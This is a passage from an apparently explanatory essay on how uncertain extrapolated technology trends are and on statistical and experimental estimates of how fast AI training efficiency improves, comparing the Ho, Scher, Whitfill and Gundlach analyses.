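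To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies by $\tau$ and adds the result to today's value. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the $\tau$ years and contribute a variance of $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also off, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and since the forecaster multiplies it by $\tau$, that contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together:

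$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Future shocks dominate at first. Once the horizon is longer than the history behind the forecast, uncertainty about the slope matters more.

Farmer and Lafond make two corrections. Because $K$ is itself an estimate from the same few years, they multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. Shocks also tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another, which statisticians call autocorrelation. They model this by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next. If $S$ stands for the bracket in the simple formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

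$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2 S - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{S}{m}\right)\right]$$

which reduces to the simple formula when $\theta$ is zero.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and estimating the drift from only five yearly changes each time. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but their size matched the prediction only when $\theta$ was set to 0.63, which roughly doubles the expected squared error. They chose that value to fit the same errors they were explaining, and direct estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25. They also concede that a single $\theta$ for all technologies is probably wrong. The test is therefore good evidence for how errors grow but weaker evidence for how large they are. The forecasts also showed signs of bias beyond about 11 years, with actual progress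 slightly slower than the trend implied.

Suppose a technology has a yearly volatility of 0.3, typical of the computer hardware in the sample, and the forecaster has ten past changes to work from. One standard deviation, which covers the outcome about two times in three, is then a factor of:

| Years ahead | Simple formula | With $\theta$ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
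| 10 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Each factor both multiplies and divides the forecast. For a forecast of 100 units in ten years, the simple formula gives a range of 26 to 380. Covering the outcome 19 times in 20 requires squaring the factor, which widens the range to about 7 to 1,500.

AI series are shorter than this example, and probably more volatile. A series that begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 had three full yearly changes by late 2026. With $m = 3$, the small-sample correction divides by zero, so such a short history sets no useful limit on the error. Adding more models from the same years helps less than one would expect because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last points, so improving the estimate mainly requires more years of data.

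Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had more volatile progress. On average, volatility $K$ was about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, and Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason for this relationship. Only five of the technologies became cheaper by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Sequencing improved fastest, at 2.3× a year, while the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4× a year. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating volatility to speed, and extending them to the growth rate of compute gives a $K$ of about 0.7 or 1.15. With 15 years of data and no allowance for autocorrelation, a three-year forecast would have a central projection of 85×, with one standard deviation being a factor of 3.6 or 9. The projected amount of compute could easily arrive ten months to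 a year and a half early or late.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because it applies a relation between product costs far beyond its range. The long pauses and sudden jumps in the record for the largest training run do suggest high volatility. But large errors matter less when a trend is steep. An error of a factor of four would be disastrous for a forecast of aluminium prices, but for AI training compute it is less than a year's growth.

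### The S-curve problem

The random-walk model assumes that the drift stays constant, yet most growth eventually slows. The usual description of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic or S-curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $r$ the initial growth rate and $t_0$ the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Early on it almost coincides with the exponential $Le^{r(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

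$$\frac{\text{logistic}}{\text{exponential}} = 1 - \frac{y}{L}$$

The gap between the curves, as a share of the exponential, therefore equals the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of its ceiling, the logistic is 10% below the exponential, and at half its ceiling, it is half the exponential's value. Sevilla and colleagues allow for a factor-of-two error in each compute estimate, so a series could be halfway to its ceiling without any single estimate clearly departing from the exponential.

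A logistic curve that starts out growing 4.4× a year takes only about 18 months to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, and another 18 months to reach 90%. The slowdown shows up in growth rates before it shows up in levels. In the year before the halfway point, the logistic grows 2.7×, while an exponential with the same initial growth rate grows 4.4×. But the difference is easy to miss if the measurements at either end of that year can be off by up to a factor of two. A good fit to past data is therefore compatible both with a ceiling decades away and with one that the series will reach in three years. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes the same difficulty for products such as heat pumps and electric vehicles, whose growth is hardest to project when they are new and the data cover few years.

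Evidence that a trend will reach a ceiling usually has to come from outside the trend's own data. For example, Baumgärtner and Farmer see no significant departure from exponential growth in solar and wind deployment so far. But they point out that at current growth rates, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then.

Breaking a trend into its parts can also reveal a limit. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both the panels and the other building costs have fallen by about 12% a year, and they project a cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. Moore's 1975 revision also relied on breaking a trend into its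 parts.

### A slowdown and a sudden acceleration

A trend that has held for years can slow, as it did for hard disks. The number of bits manufacturers could fit on a square inch of disk grew by 60% to 100% a year from the early 1990s until about 2005. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and his colleague Chang Soo Kim projected growth of 40% a year. At that rate, a small drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes by 2020. But density grew by only about 10% a year from 2010 to 2016, and two-disk drives of that size held 2 terabytes in 2020.

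The projection was too high by a factor of 20. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with the volatility they measured for disk costs (0.32) and their correction for autocorrelation, gives a standard deviation of about a factor of six over 11 years. If density was as volatile as cost, the error was less than two standard deviations. An error range of two standard deviations would then have covered the outcome, but it would have been too wide to help anyone plan a data centre.

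The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster after 2007 than its earlier trend implied. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, halving roughly every 20 months. Laboratories then replaced the old method with machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and by October 2011 the cost was under $8,000. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been about $1.3 million, about 170 times as much.

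No error range based on data from before 2007 would have come close to including the fall in sequencing costs that followed. Yearly volatility before 2007 was only about 0.2, so one standard deviation over four years was a factor of about two. Farmer and Lafond list a volatility of 0.83 for sequencing, but their series includes the sudden fall, so a forecaster in 2007 could not have known that figure. Extending the 2007–2011 trend would also have misled forecasters, since it gives a cost of under $50 per genome in 2014, when the actual cost was above $5,000. Estimating volatility from calm periods makes forecasters overconfident, and AI forecasters have no long record to show how often trends break this way.

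### Which technologies enter the databases

The back-tests may also overstate the accuracy of extrapolation because of how researchers chose the technologies. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find that met their basic requirements. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from published experience curves, which are not a representative sample. People tend to publish such curves for products that succeeded, and technologies that companies abandon early rarely leave a ten-year record of costs and production.

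Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their 66 technologies because their improvement was not statistically significant. These included crude oil, maize, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The restriction makes sense for their purpose, since they were studying technologies that improve. But they applied it using each complete series, and someone extrapolating early progress in 1960 couldn't have known which technologies would later fail the test.

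The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals that Farmer and Lafond classify as chemical. Much of the chemical data comes from a Boston Consulting Group book published in 1972, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making chemicals from oil. When Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random, errors grew in the same way as before. The result therefore doesn't depend on a small group of series, but this check can't correct for technologies that never entered the database.

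Selection affects AI forecasts in a similar way. Forecasters study training compute partly because it has grown so fast. Some of the fastest-growing series in any large collection can be expected to slow down later, because part of their speed was luck. None of these studies measures the size of this effect.

### The comparison with other methods

Defenders of extrapolation reply that a forecaster has to use some method, and that the alternatives have generally done worse. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert judgement with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The forecasts from experience curves did better, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Both approaches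 tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods. The same review describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts for the next four years all fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

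Forecasts from the large models that climate researchers use to plan energy policy have also been too pessimistic about solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models, and 85% of the scenarios had solar investment costs above their median forecast. Most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting prices, so extrapolation's advantage here came partly from starting with current data.

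Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar prices. In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and they expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year. Their central forecast implies about $0.34 by 2023, in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical cost that year at $0.26. The forecast's standard deviation at ten years was a factor of about two, so the result is well within one standard deviation, although the datasets differ. Baumgärtner and Farmer also say that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of past forecasts. Farmer is a co-author of four of the studies discussed here, so much of this favourable record comes from one group's tests of its own approach.

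These successes all concern the cost of a well-defined product, such as a watt of solar capacity. Results are less consistent for broader measures of progress. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same family of rules to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. The rules had performed almost identically on product costs, but here their forecasts differed. Two implied that progress would double in about five years, while Wright's law implied that slow learning would delay the doubling by 18 years.

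## Statistical estimates of how fast training efficiency improves

Training efficiency has no direct record like the prices used in back-tests on solar panels and hard disks. Developers publish, at most, how much compute a model took and how well it scored, so researchers infer efficiency gains from the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In both cases, any mistake about how much the inputs contributed makes the estimate wrong.

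### Separating methods from compute

Suppose a model's score on some test, $P$, rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute, $C$, as long as developers keep using the same methods:

$$P = k \ln C + b$$

Here $k$ is the value of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If the best scores rise by $s$ a year and the logarithm of compute by $g_C$, then training efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of

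$$g_A = \frac{s}{k} - g_C$$

The fraction $s/k$ is the growth of effective compute, so subtracting the actual growth of compute leaves efficiency.

Researchers can measure $s$ and $g_C$ fairly well, but $k$ is harder to estimate because developers enlarged their training runs and improved their methods in the same years. A newer model usually has both advantages over an older one, so the data show only the combined effect. If researchers overestimate $k$, they will underestimate progress in methods, and vice versa. Estimating $k$ accurately requires models of different sizes that share the same methods, and developers rarely publish such sets.

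### Image classification

Danny Hernandez and his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown avoided the need for $k$ by holding performance fixed. In 2020 they re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. Training efficiency therefore improved by about 1.7× a year, halving the compute needed every 15 to 16 months.

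The result depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because older methods could have reached it with modestly more compute. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain almost everything, since an early model might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it, if it could reach it at all. Moving from an easy target to a hard one can change the estimated pace about tenfold. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, so 44× is probably low for the field as a whole.

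In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu therefore fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws to published ImageNet results, which gave a single rate without requiring a performance target. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval that Tadepalli gives as 4 to 25 months. The central estimate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, slightly less than Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Over three quarters of the algorithmic gain came from using compute more efficiently, and the rest from using data more efficiently.

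*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that averaging over targets requires a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The 2024 estimate for language models

The figure of 3× a year that forecasters usually quote for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers, added 25 evaluations of their own, and could use 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by the error in predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for testing language models. Researchers had reported results on these tests for years, which allowed comparisons across a decade.

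They started from a scaling law that splits a model's error $L$ into a part due to its limited number of parameters, $N$, and a part due to its limited number of training tokens, $D$. They then let both parts shrink with the publication date, $t$ years after a base year:

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}$$

where $A$, $B$ and the exponents are fitted constants. Say that doubling the data cuts the second part by 3%, and that a year of better methods also cuts it by 3%. A year of progress is then worth a doubling of the data. In general, effective data grows at a logarithmic rate of $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$ a year and effective parameters at $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$. Because training compute is about $6ND$, the two rates add up to the growth in efficiency.

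By this calculation, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means training efficiency improved 2.7× per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and scored each by how well it predicted results for models left out of the fit. Together, the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider range of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

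The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the central estimate but reports a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the paper's co-authors, says the interval widened because the team recalculated it with updated data. The review lists the range as 1.5× to 64× a year and labels it a 95% interval. The economist Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but the review says it changed the numbers little. The best-known estimate is therefore compatible with efficiency progress anywhere from barely faster than Moore's law to far faster than the growth of training compute.

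Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. That total is sensitive to the halving time, and a halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give only about 7,400× over the nine years. Ho and colleagues also warn that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000×. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in text prediction under a different method, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added.

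The paper gives mixed evidence on whether the gains came smoothly. When the researchers allowed the rate to change once, at the start of some year, the estimated rate was faster after the change for every year they tried, but the difference was clear only for 2017. They say they could not have detected a small change with their data. They also estimated the contribution of the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older design's compute must rise to match it, was 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 46×. One invention would then account for about a fifth of nine years' progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress comes from many small improvements that average out. When the researchers tried to estimate the rate without transformers, they had too little data to draw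 a conclusion.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Measures of text prediction leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Benchmarks that test reasoning or coding capture more of it, but most go out of date within a year or two, once the best models score near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal, and its score follows an S-curve as its capability rises relative to the difficulty. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from each one's set. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models.

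Ho and colleagues estimated the value of compute, $k$, using only families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same data and algorithms. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168. With that value, the quality of methods, $b$, rose by 0.297 capability units a year among the most capable models, so efficiency grew about 6× a year ($e^{0.297/0.168}$).

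The formula for $g_A$ gives nearly the same answer from round numbers. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, which at $k = 0.168$ corresponds to effective compute growing 26× a year. Dividing by the 5× growth in frontier training compute leaves 5.3×. It is also easy to see why the answer is so unstable:

| $k$ estimated from | $k$ | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
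| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A lower $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the improvement to compute, and it makes each unit of the remaining improvement equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the low value for Llama 3.1, which they could not explain, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. The first row has the opposite problem. Later models tend to be both larger and better designed, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

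To check the result, the researchers also ran a regression on compute and release date together, which gave 20× a year, and directly compared models with similar capability, which gave anything from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They find it reassuring that these results broadly agree with the main one, but with ranges this wide, disagreement was unlikely.

### Catch-up progress and the figure of 60×

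The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher measured trends across models released between 2023 and 2025 rather than estimating $k$. He used capability scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each capability level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the lowest known training compute for that level fell.

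Scher's headline estimate of about 60× a year (1.76 orders of magnitude) is a mean of the slopes, with weights he chose subjectively. The median slope is 16× a year, less than a third of the headline figure. For the following year, he expected 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models, which can produce absurd estimates. According to Epoch AI, the slope at one capability level implied that training efficiency improved 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year.

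Even with perfect data, Scher's number would differ from the others because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Ho and colleagues' 6× describes how methods improved among models that were the most capable at their release. Followers have options that leaders lack, above all distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. But distillation can't take a developer beyond the capabilities of the best existing model it can learn from. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce that model's abilities, but it doesn't show how to train a more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

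| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.7× | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Compute for a fixed ImageNet performance | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a fixed error in text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability, among the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
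| MIRI, 2025 | Least training compute for a capability already reached | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× |

Forecasting what the leading companies will build next requires the rate of progress at the frontier. The rate of catch-up progress is useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon a small group could reproduce today's best model. Because the 60× figure measures catch-up progress, using it in Aschenbrenner's sum would be a mistake even if it were exact.

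### Whether better developers also train bigger models

In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the date. That can't be literally true, since it would put every company and university on the same level in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what goes wrong when developers differ. Leaving aside the limit set by the number of parameters, the error follows

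$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t - \beta\epsilon$$

where $t$ is again the time since the base year and $\epsilon$ is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The researcher can't observe $\epsilon$, so its effect ends up in the other terms.

If developers with better methods also use more data, their low error looks like a benefit of the data. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with a large dataset probably also has good engineers, but a company whose methods already give it the best product has less reason to pay for more data.

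He simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between methods and data, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He cautions that the exact size of the effect depends on how much he let developers differ.

A separate comparison in the note suggests a much larger error, one that overstates progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping methods fixed give a $\beta$ of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. If the experimental value is right for these models and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ stays the same, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, and efficiency would grow only 12% a year. Epoch AI calls this "potentially quite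 a devastating rebuttal".

The comparison is probably less damaging than it looks. Whitfill describes it as a first pass and notes that the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is how they treat the part of the error that no amount of data or compute removes. The experiments estimate it separately, but Ho and colleagues leave it out of their preferred formula because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Treating all error as removable makes any improvement look small relative to the total, whether it came from more data or from a later date. As a result, both $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ shrink, but their ratio changes much less. Ho and colleagues report that adding the missing term made no practical difference to the halving time. This addresses part of the concern raised by the ninefold gap, but not the differences between developers,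 which could bias the estimate in either direction. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the methods themselves.

### Better data, larger teachers and tuned benchmarks

A gain of 10× a year would make a model released six years after another about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could do that. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 have recognisably similar designs, though they came out almost six years apart. The review suggests that much of the gain came from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Another possibility is that a few inventions save more compute the larger the training run, which retraining experiments can test. The statistical estimates can't separate these causes. For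 example, a cleaner dataset and an algorithm that learns more from the same dataset have the same effect in the formula of Ho and colleagues.

The distinction between better data and better algorithms matters little for predicting what a given amount of compute will achieve, but it affects how long the trend can last. Spending on expert-written training examples can rise or fall with investment, whereas an algorithm remains available once discovered. Synthetic data and distillation also create an accounting error. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final model, so if a larger model wrote the training data, the larger model's compute is left out and the benefit is counted as an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate for this reason. Including them changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×, but developers often don't disclose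 distillation, so the excluded group is surely incomplete.

Companies also train with benchmarks in mind, which raises scores more than general ability. Partly for this reason, one commenter on a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* calls 60× an overestimate, though he finds it plausible that the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls 16× to 26× a year. Participants also disagree about whether to count reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. Scher considers it an invention like any other, comparable to the transformer. But a reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers, so some of the apparent saving in training compute may have shifted to running the model.

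Ho and colleagues tested for benchmark tuning by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements with ones they leave out. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which equals two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference could be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because training on exam-like questions could raise scores on both groups of benchmarks without helping much with real work.

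Comparing two models avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI infers an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison, based on how GPT models' MMLU scores rise with compute. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, but it is evidence of several-fold yearly progress that doesn't rely on the formula Whitfill criticised.

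### The falling price of running a model

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that seem to agree: the halving time of 8 months; a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and about 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The third figure is for the cost of running a finished model, which the operator pays with every answer, rather than the one-time cost of training it.

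One estimate uses the lowest price at which openly available models reached a fixed score on tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many companies can offer an open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Excluding hardware improvements of about 1.3× a year, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell 3.2× a year between April 2024 and November 2025, according to Tadepalli (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×). Raw prices for a fixed capability have fallen much faster, by between 9× and 900× a year depending on the test and the score.

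Prices can fall without any gain in training efficiency. A developer can train a smaller model for longer until it performs as well as a larger one, and the smaller model is cheaper to use because it has fewer parameters. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. A company that did this would cut its price about tenfold while using far more training compute for the same performance. Correcting for hardware or looking only at open models does not remove this effect. A forecaster who treats a price chart as a measure of training efficiency could therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

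### Pooling the estimates

Tadepalli needed a single rate for his simulations of whether AI research could accelerate itself. The simulations depend on how much work a fixed stock of chips can do, so he gave half the weight to the 3.2× from *The Price of Progress*. He gave a sixth each to the 2.7× for language models, the 2.5× for image classification, and about 1.1× from experiments that retrained older models, which counts only the gains that do not depend on the size of the training run. The weighted geometric mean is 2.5× a year. Without the retraining figure, the same relative weights would give 3×.

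His simulations draw the rate from a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. That range averages the error margins of the individual sources but does not account for the disagreement between them, so one of the four estimates lies well below it. The four also exclude the 6× from stitched benchmarks and Scher's catch-up figures, the two estimates that cover the most recent training methods. The range is defensible as an input for a model of running efficiency, but it is probably too low and certainly too narrow as a measure of training efficiency.

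Epoch AI's review gives a higher estimate for training efficiency when post-training is included, around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Its author cautions that his answer might change from day to day. Over three years, 2.5× a year compounds to about 16×, and 10× a year to 1,000×.

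## Experiments that retrain old and new algorithms side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment Whitfill recommends. They trained language models with old and new methods and compared them to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

### Changing one component at a time

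The researchers started with ablations, experiments that swap out one part of a system to see how much it mattered. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, over 100,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. For each component, they trained one version with the newer method and one with the older, and measured how much compute each needed to reach an error of 5.3 on unseen text. The ratio of the two amounts is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

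| Newer method | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | The rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model records word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function each artificial neuron applies | 1.17× |
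| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05× |

No single change doubled efficiency. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, but multiplying the gains from the separate changes would give a factor of 21.7. Most forecasts assume that gains multiply, so combining a list of published improvements this way would overstate progress.

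They attribute this to components suiting one another. An antique engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in the car it came from, so testing it in the modern car exaggerates how much engines have improved. They found the same pattern when they undid four post-2017 changes together. The separate gains implied a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The 1.33× figure is uncertain because it comes from lines fitted through many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, much closer to the prediction.

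Some improvements were too hard to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, up to 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together and by 7.9 gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

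The missing factor could come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. To check, the researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute:

$$\text{Transformer: } L - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad \text{LSTM: } L - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Here 1.9 is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The Transformer's larger exponent means that its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with $C$:

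$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{0.093/0.067} \approx C^{1.39}$$

The Transformer's advantage, $C_{\text{LSTM}}/C$, therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it was 7.9× at the error of 5.3 used in the ablations and 29× at an error of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77×. Neither the four later changes to the Transformer nor the choice between AdamW and SGD changed the exponent much.

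A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Kaplan formula gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

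Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute wasted by following Kaplan's advice, assuming the Chinchilla law was true, and did not retrain any models for this comparison. The waste came to only 1.2× with 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× with 10²² and 18× with 10²⁴. The mistake may have gone uncorrected for two years because it wasted little compute until models became large. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's advice, so the real gain from correcting it could be smaller.

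The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan advised | 352× |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× |
| Total since 2012 | about 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 2.6× is spread over 11 years, which is only about 1.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain might be 20×, less than the 32× expected from ten years of Moore's law.

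On these figures, efficiency grew about 2.1× a year at the scale of notable models, compared with about 2.8× in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The remaining gap of 6.5× could be due to better data, untested inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

### Measured progress without new ideas

These results imply that measured efficiency can keep growing each year because of rising compute, without any new algorithms. Suppose a company adopts the Transformer and for the next three years changes nothing except its training compute, which grows 5× a year. Compute rises 125-fold, and the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM rises by 125^0.39, or about 6.5×. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference would report efficiency growth of nearly 1.9× a year.

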